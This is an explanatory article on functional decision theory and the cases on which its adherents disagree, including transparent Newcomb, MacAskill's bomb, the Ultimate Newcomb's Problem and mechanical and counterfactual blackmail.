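# Cases where functional decision theorists disagree about the correct verdict

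## What functional decision theory tells an agent to do

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice designed for situations in which someone else can predict what an agent will do. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of the mathematical function that its brain or program is computing, and picks the output that would make the whole world go best. Most other theories of choice compare physical acts instead. A good predictor has in effect worked out the same function in advance, so when the agent imagines choosing differently, it also imagines a different prediction. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) named the theory and gave its standard statement.

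Functional decision theorists agree about the textbook problem that motivates their theory. They disagree about what an agent should do when it has already seen the prediction, can calculate it, or has learned a mathematical fact that the bargain depended on. To follow these disputes, a reader needs to understand the textbook problem, one equation, and how an agent uses what it learns.

### Newcomb's problem

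The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor filled box B, or left it empty, after forecasting the agent's choice, and her forecasts of such choices have been right 99% of the time. She put the million in if she expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. She has since left. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

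Causal decision theorists, who rank acts by what they cause, take both boxes. Nothing the agent does now can change the probability that box B is full, and whatever that probability is, taking the other box as well adds $1,000.

An FDT agent does a different sum. She compares a world in which her decision function outputs "one box" with a world in which it outputs "two boxes", and in each she lets the prediction follow the output with 99% reliability:

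- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So she takes one box.

One objection is that an agent who understands FDT is nearly certain that she will one-box, and therefore about 99% sure that the million is in the box, so she might as well take the other $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that to imagine herself two-boxing, she has to imagine her function giving a different output, and in that imagined world the predictor foresaw this choice and the box is probably empty. She does not use her actual confidence that the box is full when she compares the two options. Much of the later disagreement is about how far this reply applies when the agent has stronger evidence, such as being able to see the money.

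### Subjunctive dependence

The 99% figure alone does not justify the FDT calculation. Evidential decision theorists, who choose the act that would be the best news to receive, get the same two totals just by noting that one-boxers tend to be rich. FDT agents need a reason to treat the prediction as varying with their choice, and they do not treat everything correlated with their choice that way.

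Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between two things that would both be different if a certain function had a different output. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who reads 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, although no signal passes between them, because both displays depend on the same sum. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, because the second would still be pink if the owner of the first had bought a green one.

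Ordinary causation counts as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies the first calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different. The predictor in Newcomb's problem resembles the second calculator because, to the extent that her model of the agent is accurate, she is computing the same function that the agent will later compute.

The standard contrasting case is the smoking lesion, set in an imaginary world where a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, so the simplest kind of evidential decision theorist abstains. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning and the cancer would be no less likely if her decision function had a different output.

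### The rule and its diagram

In symbols, the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares give as their equation 4 is:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) := \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x}) = a\right)\right)$$

Here *P* is the agent's probability distribution, *x* is what it has observed, 𝒜 is the set of available actions and *V* is the value of the outcome. *G* is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one thing depends on another. One node stands for the output of the agent's decision function on these inputs. The underlining marks it as a name for that output, which the agent can use before knowing what the output is.

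The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting a node to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, then following the arrows outward and recomputing everything they reach. For each possible action, the agent supposes that its function outputs that action, works out what else would change, and calculates the expected value of the result. It then outputs the action with the highest expected value.

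In the graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function's output to both the agent's act and the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. Functional decision theory intervenes on the function's output, which affects the prediction, so it recommends taking only box B. A causal decision theorist instead intervenes on the physical act, which has no arrow to the prediction, and therefore recommends taking both boxes.

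FDT takes the diagram *G* as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the world as it would be if the sentence were true, but nobody knows how to define one, because there is no accepted theory of logical counterfactuals (statements of what would be the case if a function had a different output from its actual one). Causal decision theorists also take a diagram as given. Pearl explained how to infer its causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to infer the logical dependencies that FDT's diagram also includes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory".

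Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask how an agent can recognize that an opponent runs its own algorithm if the opponent's copy is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. They also describe an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the reverse otherwise. It is easy to draw the right diagram for that opponent by hand, but hard to give a general method that would produce it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online encyclopedia entry, is still more cautious, saying that diagrams of this type may not cover anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places.

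None of this causes trouble in Newcomb's problem, because the story more or less determines where the arrows go. In the contested cases, two people can both accept equation 4, draw different arrows, and reach opposite verdicts without either making an arithmetic mistake.

### What an observation changes

Causal and evidential decision theorists handle new information in the usual way, by updating. They drop the possibilities that an observation or a calculation has ruled out, then compare options within what is left. In equation 4, the observation *x* appears only inside the name of the node. When the agent observes something new, it keeps the worlds that the observation excludes and instead changes which output of its function it imagines varying.

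Parfit's hitchhiker shows the effect. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but can detect a lie with 99% accuracy. The agent values her life at $1,000,000. Once she has reached the city, should she pay?

An agent who updates on being safe reasons that she will stay safe whatever she does and that paying would cost her $1,000, so she keeps the money. Because the driver can foresee this, such agents rarely get out of the desert.

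An FDT agent's diagram has one node for her function's output on the input "I am in the city" and another for its output on "I am still in the desert". Once she arrives, she intervenes on the first node, but the driver's forecast also depends on that node. If the output is "pay", she loses $1,000 with probability 0.99 and her life with probability 0.01, an expected loss of $10,990. If it is "refuse", the driver leaves her behind 99 times in 100, for an expected loss of $990,000, so she pays. She knows she is in the city, and is probably still in the desert only in the hypothetical where she refuses.

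FDT agents still respond to ordinary evidence. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2009) describes a theory that also has no explicit updating step and applies it to an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program must state the probability of red, and it scores higher the more probability it gives to the colour drawn. The program never discards a possible order of draws, and it picks the rule with the best average score over all of them. That rule is to state the share of the remaining balls that are red, which is one half at first and four ninths if the first ball was red. An agent that updated in the normal way would give the same numbers. The two methods give different answers only when something in the worlds that the evidence rules out depends on what the agent does in this one, and a predictor creates that dependence.

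### Actions and policies

Equation 4 ranks actions, one observation at a time. The alternative is to rank policies, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Arbital writes FDT in this form:

$$\mathsf{Q}(s) = \Big(\underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{i} \mathcal{U}(o_i)\cdot \mathbb{P}\big(\ulcorner \mathsf{Q}=\pi \urcorner \triangleright o_i\big)\Big)(s)$$

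**Q** is the agent's algorithm, *s* its sense data, π a policy from the set Π, and 𝒰 the utility of an outcome *o*. The expression with the triangle is the probability of that outcome, supposing as a logical fact that the algorithm outputs π. The sense data appear only outside the large bracket, so they don't affect which policy is chosen and are used only to look up the action that the chosen policy assigns. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the same order, in which the agent first finds the best mapping from inputs to outputs and then applies it to the input.

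In the hitchhiker case both versions pay. They differ when several copies of an agent receive different inputs and have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees 1, the other sees 2, and both win a prize if they name different letters. A copy that varies only its output on "1" can't tell what its twin will do on "2", and if the two reason alike they may both say A. A copy that ranks policies can choose the whole policy "A on 1, B on 2", and so can its twin. Wei Dai found this fault in his own first version, which ranked actions, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the fix to February 2010.

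Soares and Fallenstein give a more general argument for choosing policies. An agent that picks policies can always imitate one that updates, by adopting the policy of doing what an updater would do in each situation, but an agent that updates cannot always imitate one that picks policies.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes to their paper that they prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies, and that they wrote equation 4 in terms of actions to keep the exposition simple. As far as they could tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with more than one agent. A criticism of equation 4 as printed may therefore not apply to the version they prefer.

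### Three theories and their adherents

FDT is the latest of three closely related theories. Yudkowsky first proposed timeless decision theory (TDT), in which the agent still updates on its observations. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) condensed it to the advice to choose as though controlling the output of the computation one implements, and *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) explained it at greater length. Before the longer version appeared, Wei Dai published what became updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent judges everything from the standpoint it had before observing anything. Since the 2010 repair, UDT has ranked whole policies. FDT keeps the surgery on a diagram from TDT and, in its preferred version, the choice of policies from UDT. The adherents, in a broad sense, are the people who accept that an agent chooses the output of its computation,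 whichever of the three theories they defend. Besides Yudkowsky, Soares and Wei Dai, they include Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* (2006) came before all three theories, and Vladimir Nesov, who in 2009 devised a much-discussed case in which a predictor asks for money after a coin has landed the wrong way. Vladimir Slepnev published several of the hardest problems, and Benja Fallenstein and Abram Demski worked on the formal side. Much of their argument was about UDT, so a verdict that one of them defended is not automatically a verdict of FDT.

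The three theories differ most in what they hold fixed. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* specifies that a TDT agent holds fixed whatever lies upstream of its output in the diagram and recalculates what lies downstream. Demski describes UDT as judging policies by their expected utility according to the prior, meaning the agent's probabilities before it learned anything. The difficulty is then in specifying the prior. Leaving out mathematics is harder than leaving out how a coin landed, because an agent needs some mathematics to compare policies at all, and anything it has proved before it starts comparing will look like a fixed feature of every world it considers. Newcomb's problem doesn't raise this difficulty, since the agent there has neither seen the prediction nor computed it. In the cases that divide the adherents, the agent has seen or computed the prediction,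 or has learned some other fact that bears on the bargain, so the adherents have to decide which facts it may treat as settled when it chooses.

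## Should an agent act on a prediction it can see or work out?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot see what the predictor forecast. Drescher's *Good and Real* has a version in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what is in box B before she chooses. As Yudkowsky and Soares state the rule, the predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if the forecast was that the agent would leave the $1,000 in box A behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent finds both boxes full, should she leave the $1,000?

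### The agent who sees a full box

The most common answer is no. Causal and evidential decision theorists both update on what the agent sees, then compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends this answer in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He grants that nearly everyone who leaves the $1,000 gets $1,000,000, and that most people who take both boxes get only $1,000. He still thinks taking both is the rational choice, because it guarantees $1,000 more.

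As in the hitchhiker case, an FDT agent intervenes on her function's output for what she has observed, here "box B is full". The forecast determines whether she sees a full box or an empty one, and therefore which of her outputs controls her body. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that the agent would take both boxes if she found box B empty, since under this rule nothing depends on what she does then. The sums are:

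- Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So she leaves the $1,000. (The odd $10 in the first sum comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs and the agent picks up $1,000 beside an empty box.)

In the second sum she gives 99% of the weight to a world in which box B is empty, although she is looking at a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that she knows the box is full, but as in the ordinary problem, she doesn't use that knowledge when she compares her options. If her response to a full box were to take both, the predictor would most likely have left box B empty, and she would not see the million dollars. They add that causal decision theorists imagine something equally impossible, a world in which a reliable predictor errs exactly when the agent changes her mind.

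That last point shows that FDT agents are no more deluded than causal ones. It doesn't settle which impossibility an agent ought to imagine, and on that question Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from how well each agent does. Causal and evidential agents who knew they were about to face transparent boxes would bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000. An evidential agent would even pay for a blindfold, because she would take both boxes if she saw the larger prize, and the predictor would therefore leave it out. An FDT agent does equally well without binding herself or wearing a blindfold.

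Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that this problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver and the predictor each provide something worth $1,000,000 if and only if they predict that the agent will give up $1,000 afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to the vividness of the money, or to a feeling that it is wrong to cheat someone who saved your life. An adherent who pays the driver after reaching the city has little basis for rejecting the same reasoning here.

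### What exactly does the predictor forecast?

The calculation above assumed that the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing a *full* box. People who retell the story often leave this out and say only that she fills box B if she expects the agent to take one box. That is enough when box B is opaque, because the agent has only one situation to respond to. With transparent boxes, the agent may see box B full or empty, so there are four possible policies. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* names them. A one-boxer always leaves the $1,000 and a two-boxer always takes it. A conformist leaves it if the million is there and takes it if box B is empty. A rebel does the opposite.

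If the predictor aims only to forecast the agent's actual choice correctly, that aim doesn't determine how to fill the box for a conformist, since either forecast would come true, or for a rebel, since neither would. The story then needs a further rule for filling the box.

Suppose the predictor fills box B only if she forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 whether box B was full or empty. At 99% accuracy, an agent with that policy (a one-boxer) earns 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and no other policy averages more than $11,000. The version of FDT that ranks policies therefore recommends being a one-boxer. But the predictor will be wrong about roughly one in a hundred one-boxers, who will find box B empty. This version of FDT still recommends that they leave the $1,000 they can see and get nothing.

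The table gives the expected earnings of each policy under this rule and two others, assuming the predictor answers her question correctly 99% of the time.

| Policy | Filled if agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing B full | Filled if agent would leave it on seeing B empty | Filled if agent would leave it in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxer | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
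| Conformist | $990,010 | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Rebel | $10,010 | $990,990 | $10,010 |

Each column has a different best policy. Under the first rule, an FDT agent who finds box B empty should take the $1,000. Under the other two, she should leave it. Under the second rule, she should also take both boxes if B is full, which reverses the usual verdict. So knowing that the boxes are transparent and B is empty is enough for a causal decision theorist to choose, but an FDT agent also needs to know the rule.

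The two versions of FDT also differ in the last column. Take an agent who applies equation 4 to one observation at a time and expects that she would take both boxes if box B were full. On seeing an empty box, she calculates that leaving the $1,000 is worth $10,010 and taking it is worth $11,000, so she takes it. If she then considers the full box, expecting that she would take the $1,000 if box B were empty, leaving the $1,000 is worth $10,990 and taking it is worth $11,000. Each choice is the best reply to the other, so she has no reason to change either, and she expects $11,000. An agent who ranks whole policies expects $990,000. The difference seems to matter even with one agent and a predictor, although Yudkowsky and Soares thought it mattered only in dilemmas with several agents.

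Some people who would leave the $1,000 when they can see that the other box is full would take it if they saw that the box was empty. In a thread about *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem*, one commenter argued that the agent should leave the $1,000 in either case and that "if you can manage that part properly you never actually have to." Another replied that people should change their behaviour when they get new evidence, and that if the predictor is never wrong, an agent who takes only an empty box contradicts the story.

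With an infallible predictor, both of them have a point. The policy of leaving the $1,000 costs nothing, since an agent who has it never meets the empty box. For that reason the commenter wedrifid, in a LessWrong discussion of *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, a 2013 puzzle by Yudkowsky, preferred a version in which the predictor follows the usual procedure 99.99% of the time and inverts it at random in the remaining 0.01%. In that version, an agent with this policy sometimes does face an empty box. wedrifid would still leave the $1,000, reasoning that the policy loses $1,000 once in 10,000 games and wins $1,000,000 in the other 9,999, but admitted that this "can sound hollow" when the only game under discussion is the one that was lost.

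### MacAskill's bomb

The empty box costs an unlucky agent $1,000. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which the agent could lose her life. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box she would choose, then put a bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right and nothing there if it chose Left. The predictor erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

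Causal and evidential decision theorists pay the $100. On MacAskill's reading, FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's function output "Left", the simulation would have done so too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100.

If she values her life at $1,000,000, as the hitchhiker does, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a billionth of a billionth of a dollar, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. She would have to value her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars before FDT recommended Right. This verdict depends mainly on the predictor's low error rate. At a $1,000,000 valuation, FDT would recommend Right if the predictor erred more than once in 10,000 cases.

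MacAskill thinks no such sum is relevant, because the agent isn't uncertain about anything. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who knows what state the world is in and what each action will yield should choose the action that yields the most. FDT violates this principle, but several commenters replied that anyone who pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the city, or who leaves $1,000 beside a full transparent box, violates it too. An adherent of FDT who adopts the principle to avoid the theory's verdict in the bomb case must therefore also give up its verdicts in the cases that made it attractive.

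Abram Demski accepted the verdict and did not find it bizarre. In his comments on MacAskill's essay he mostly defended UDT, which he considers the clearer illustration, and described FDT as an umbrella term for theories of this kind. He judges choices by their expected utility according to the prior. Because the case specifies a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error rate, it also describes outcomes in which the agent sees no bomb, and Demski insists on counting them. He would accept a decision problem only if its author could also say how agents come to be in it. He compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. If MacAskill had said only that Left is deadly and Right costs $100, with no predictor, Demski would regard it as a completely different problem.

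Another defender, Vaniver, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT), compared MacAskill's complaint to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Vaniver also conceded that considering everything connected with an action, rather than only what it causes, needs a justification, and that the published case for doing so had been less compelling than it should be.

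Both analogies leave out that the agent can still pay $100 and live, whereas the gambler has already lost and the passenger is already on the plane. The best answer available to an adherent is that the predictor was forecasting whether she would take this way out. Imagine a trillion trillion agents who would take it and as many who wouldn't. Nearly all of the first group find a bomb and pay $100. In the second group, about one agent finds a bomb, and she burns. The two sides disagree about whether that comparison should matter to *her*, and more arithmetic won't settle the disagreement.

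Wei Dai was less comfortable and first asked what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb in Left, she takes Left for free, and the predictor forecasts Left. A real agent who then finds a bomb knows that the predictor has made its one error. The simulation never tested what she does on seeing a bomb, so her willingness to take Left anyway had no effect on the prediction. Under UDT she should then pay the $100, which is also the common-sense answer. As with the transparent boxes, the verdict depends on which of the agent's responses the predictor examined.

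If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Wei Dai considered how she would reason if she were selfish in what he called an indexical way, meaning that she cares about what happens to *her*, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so the choice can't harm her. If she is real, Left will kill her. So she should choose Right. UDT cannot give this answer, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without specifying which person in them is "me". In effect, it forces an agent to be altruistic toward her copies. Wei Dai thought this was acceptable when designing an AI, which doesn't need selfish values, but a real problem for a theory meant for humans, who plausibly have them.

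Someone objected that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to take Left. Wei Dai, the founder of UDT, agreed, but noted that she could reply that she hadn't bound herself. He wasn't sure how to answer that unless selfish values are somehow mistaken. He therefore left open that a person facing the bomb might reasonably pay the $100.

Other commenters thought the answer depends on how the predictor made its forecast. One would take Left if the predictor had simulated the agent reading the note, because whoever is reading the note is then quite likely to be the simulation. If the predictor had used some other method and the agent knew the forecast, this commenter would take Right, and compared this to waking up halfway through Parfit's hitchhiker, after the driver has already decided to help. Yudkowsky and Soares do not make this distinction, since for them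 an accurate model of the agent is enough, whether or not anyone runs a simulation.

The note also raised suspicions of circularity. The predictor has to know what the note will say to forecast how the agent will respond to it, but what it says depends on her forecast. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) avoids this by restating the case without a note. The boxes are transparent, and the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. This version also answers Wei Dai's first question. FDT still recommends Left, so the ambiguity cannot be what makes the recommendation hard to accept.

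Another commenter blamed the stakes for the horror people feel at the bomb case. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death, even though no predictor is involved. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, which makes the case much like the empty transparent box, where the agent accepts a visible loss because agents who would accept it rarely have to. The stakes probably explain some of the horror, but someone who objects to FDT because it ignores what the agent can see will still object to the fine, though less strongly.

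MacAskill proposes keeping what is attractive about FDT by judging acts and dispositions separately, so that it can be best to *be* someone who takes Left and still irrational to take it. Demski replied that the best policies should recommend the best actions, and that an agent who follows causal or evidential decision theory would often, if she could, choose to follow something closer to FDT in later problems. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) disputes MacAskill's claim that the theory gives bizarre advice, and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) treats the bomb as another problem in which the forecast and the choice depend on the same decision procedure.

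### The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem

An agent may also see the forecast in a form she cannot read. In *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, box A holds $1,000 and box B displays the number 1033. A predictor called Omega chose a prime number if it forecast that the agent would take only box B, and a composite number if it forecast that she would take both. Omega's bank pays the agent $1,000,000 if the number is prime and nothing if it is composite. Omega is right 99.9% of the time.

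Separately, a lottery has drawn a number at random and will pay the agent $2,000,000 if that number is composite. Today the lottery number is also 1033. The agent has played thousands of times without seeing the two numbers match, so she has no reason to suspect a trick. She has two minutes and no calculator, and a trolley will run her over if she tries to factor the number.

Causal decision theorists take both boxes for the extra $1,000. Evidential decision theorists also take both, for a different reason. Given that the numbers match, taking both boxes is strong evidence that 1033 is composite, which would mean that the lottery pays:

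- Take both: 0.999 × $2,001,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000 = $2,000,000.
- Take only B: 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000.

FDT recommends taking only box B, as Soares argues in *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2021). Omega's number depends on the agent's decision, but the lottery's does not. When she imagines choosing differently, she should therefore imagine a different number in box B and the same number on the lottery screen, so that the two no longer match. Evidential agents treat the match as fixed and so reason as if their choice could change the lottery draw. An FDT agent does not treat the match as fixed, even though she can plainly see it, just as she does not treat the full transparent box as fixed.

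Soares then compares what the three kinds of agent earn over many days. Let *p* be the probability that the lottery draws a composite number. Suppose Omega matches the lottery number whenever it can do so and still forecast correctly, and ignore its rare errors.

- A causal agent always takes both boxes, so Omega always shows a composite number. She averages $1,000 + *p* × $2,000,000.
- An evidential agent takes both boxes only when the numbers match. If the lottery number is composite, Omega can match it, and she gets $2,001,000. If it is prime, Omega cannot match it and still forecast correctly, so Omega shows a different prime. She then takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Her average is *p* × $2,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000.
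- An FDT agent always takes only box B and averages $1,000,000 + *p* × $2,000,000.

If half of the lottery numbers are composite, these come to $1,001,000, $1,500,500 and $2,000,000. The evidential agent wins the lottery no more often than the others. Her policy only makes matches happen on days when she would have won anyway, and each match costs her $999,000 that she could have had from Omega. But the FDT agent also sees matches, always on days when she has lost the lottery. On such a day she gets $1,000,000, while an evidential agent who sees a match gets $2,001,000.

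Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed over that contrast, and many of them already took one box in the ordinary problem. wedrifid called the puzzle transparent Newcomb with redundant words added and took only box B. Carl reached the same answer by comparing two simple programs, one that always takes box B and one that takes both boxes when the numbers match. He found that the second never earns more than the first. Manfred changed his mind and chose one box after imagining a malicious Omega who arranges matches to pay out less.

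On the other side, a commenter named Richard took both boxes, reasoning that if he did so the number would be composite and he would collect $2,001,000. Others took both because they thought they could influence whether 1033 is prime, a premise one of them called "absurd-sounding". It is harder to dismiss for people who accept that an agent chooses the output of a mathematical function, because they need a reason why a decision can settle one mathematical fact but not another. Soares's reason is that Omega consulted the agent's function and the lottery did not. Some readers changed their minds, including one who first took both boxes and later said that the argument had relied too much on evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky had chosen the title as a joke, but he decided it might be accurate after seeing how many of the forum's own readers were tempted by the second box.

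Some commenters refused to answer because they thought the problem was badly formed. Yudkowsky's stipulation that Omega chooses its number independently of the lottery's can't hold for every agent. If an agent takes both boxes whenever the numbers match, Omega has to avoid matching a prime lottery number, so its choice depends on the lottery's number. Richard came to share this worry after drawing a diagram. Soares agrees that the story is incomplete, but thinks that filling the gaps can produce ties without otherwise changing the ranking of the three theories. For example, if Omega never shows an evidential agent a matching number, she always takes one box and earns as much as the FDT agent.

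One way of filling the gap favors taking both boxes instead of producing a tie. A commenter on Soares's analysis wondered whether Omega might wait until a day when the lottery number fits its prediction before letting the agent play. Suppose she plays once and only that day's draw pays her. If she is going to take one box, Omega waits for a prime and she leaves with $1,000,000. If she is going to take both, Omega waits for a composite number and she leaves with $2,001,000. The lottery is as random as before, but her decision now affects which draw counts, so an FDT agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky's version rules this out, because the agent has played thousands of games in which the numbers differed.

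The number 1033 is prime. A reader who recognizes this can infer that Omega predicted she would take one box. In effect, she faces transparent boxes again, and the earlier question returns of which of her possible responses Omega examined. Yudkowsky uses the trolley to keep the agent from finding out the prediction. Without it, she could learn the prediction by dividing 1033 by a few small primes, and with enough computing power she could learn almost any prediction by simulating the predictor.

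## Mechanical blackmail: refusing after the letter has arrived

An agent who finds a full transparent box can infer that the predictor expected her to give up $1,000. She can infer the same about a blackmailer who sends her a letter, if he writes only to people he expects to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares call their version "mechanical blackmail". A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent, and has written a program that will publish it online, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only the agent can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer wants the $1,000 but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program, which sends the letter automatically, if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving it. She is a perfect predictor. If the letter arrives, should the agent pay?

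Causal and evidential decision theorists pay, since the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. Both kinds of agent would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

An FDT agent refuses to pay, by the same reasoning that she applies to a full transparent box. The blackmailer's forecast depends on her function's output for "I have received the letter". If that output is "pay", the letter almost certainly comes and she loses $1,000, whereas if it is "refuse", almost certainly no letter comes and she loses nothing. The cases differ in that an FDT agent with transparent boxes sees a full box and leaves $1,000 behind, while she never receives a letter to refuse if the blackmailer predicts perfectly.

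### Counterfactual blackmail

The case comes from Soares and Fallenstein, who called their version "counterfactual blackmail". An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly builds a virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the system can keep it inactive by paying $100 million. The researcher is cautious and releases the virus only if the system is going to pay.

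Soares and Fallenstein used the case to argue for ranking policies. Someone designing a system that might face this blackmail would choose "never pay" over "always pay", because the researcher leaves alone systems that would refuse. Causal decision theory also recommends that design, but it recommends that the finished system pay once the virus is out. A system that ranks policies does what the best policy prescribes for that situation, so it refuses. They write that, in a sense, it acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction.

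Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" case shows that ranking policies isn't enough on its own. The researcher has the system's original source code, and the system can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains the code but before the virus is released. It would benefit from becoming a refuser, because the researcher could predict that change from the original code. But a causal agent reasons that the researcher's copy will decide independently. If the copy remains a payer, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and paying would then lose $100 million while refusing would lose $150 million. So the agent leaves itself unchanged, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid the improvement. To refuse in this case, the system must also treat its own choice and the copy's as outputs of the same function.

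### How often can the blackmailer be wrong?

An agent who refuses will never receive the letter if the blackmailer is perfect, so Yudkowsky and Soares also consider one who makes mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay, and suppose that she always recognizes a payer. The expected losses are:

- Refuse: *e* × $1,000,000.
- Pay: $1,000.

The expected costs of refusing and paying are equal when *e* is 0.001, so an FDT agent refuses if the error rate is below 0.1% and pays if it is above. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.0009 as an example of a rate at which the agent refuses, since refusing then costs $900 on average. Their example of a rate at which it pays is 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

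The break-even rate is the demand divided by the damage. With the figures from counterfactual blackmail it is two thirds, so an FDT agent would refuse even a fairly poor predictor. In mechanical blackmail it is so low that an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who was right 99% of the time, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem. She would write to one refuser in a hundred, so refusing would cost $10,000 on average. By contrast, an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. A commenter on the forum LessWrong concluded that mechanical blackmail has less bearing on real life than Newcomb's problem, because nobody meets predictors as good as mechanical blackmail requires.

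The same commenter suggested that agents who worry that paying imperfect predictors makes them easy targets could refuse at random, just often enough that blackmail earns nothing on average. A blackmailer gains $1,000 from each payment and loses $1,000,000 from each refusal, so refusing one letter in 1,001 would be enough. This works only if the blackmailer can't foresee the random draw and cares about her average profit.

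The sum also covers blackmailers who don't bother to predict. Suppose that a fraction *u* of them run the program whatever they expect the agent to do, while the rest predict perfectly. A refuser hears only from the first group and loses *u* × $1,000,000 on average. A payer hears from everyone and loses $1,000. The threshold is again one in a thousand, because all that matters is how often a refuser gets a letter. (It is a different problem if blackmailers *decide* to ignore their predictions because they expect this to make people pay.)

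### Is the letter already settled?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent should refuse even with the letter in hand, though she then knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly, because it is better to be the kind of agent who refuses. They accept that she does badly in the actual world. They also say that she wouldn't want to rewrite herself at that point to follow causal decision theory for a while, because when she imagines her theory making such exceptions, she imagines receiving more blackmail.

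A critic writing on LessWrong in 2023 argued that this reasoning comes too late, because the letter has already arrived and nothing the agent decides can undo that. Refusing may well reduce the amount of blackmail across all the situations in which someone reasons as she does, but she is in only this one, where refusing leaves her with less money. The critic thought FDT wrongly treats the dependence between choice and prediction as though it were always at full strength. Rather than return to causal decision theory, the critic proposed looking for a theory that tracks how this dependence changes over time, but had no formal version of one.

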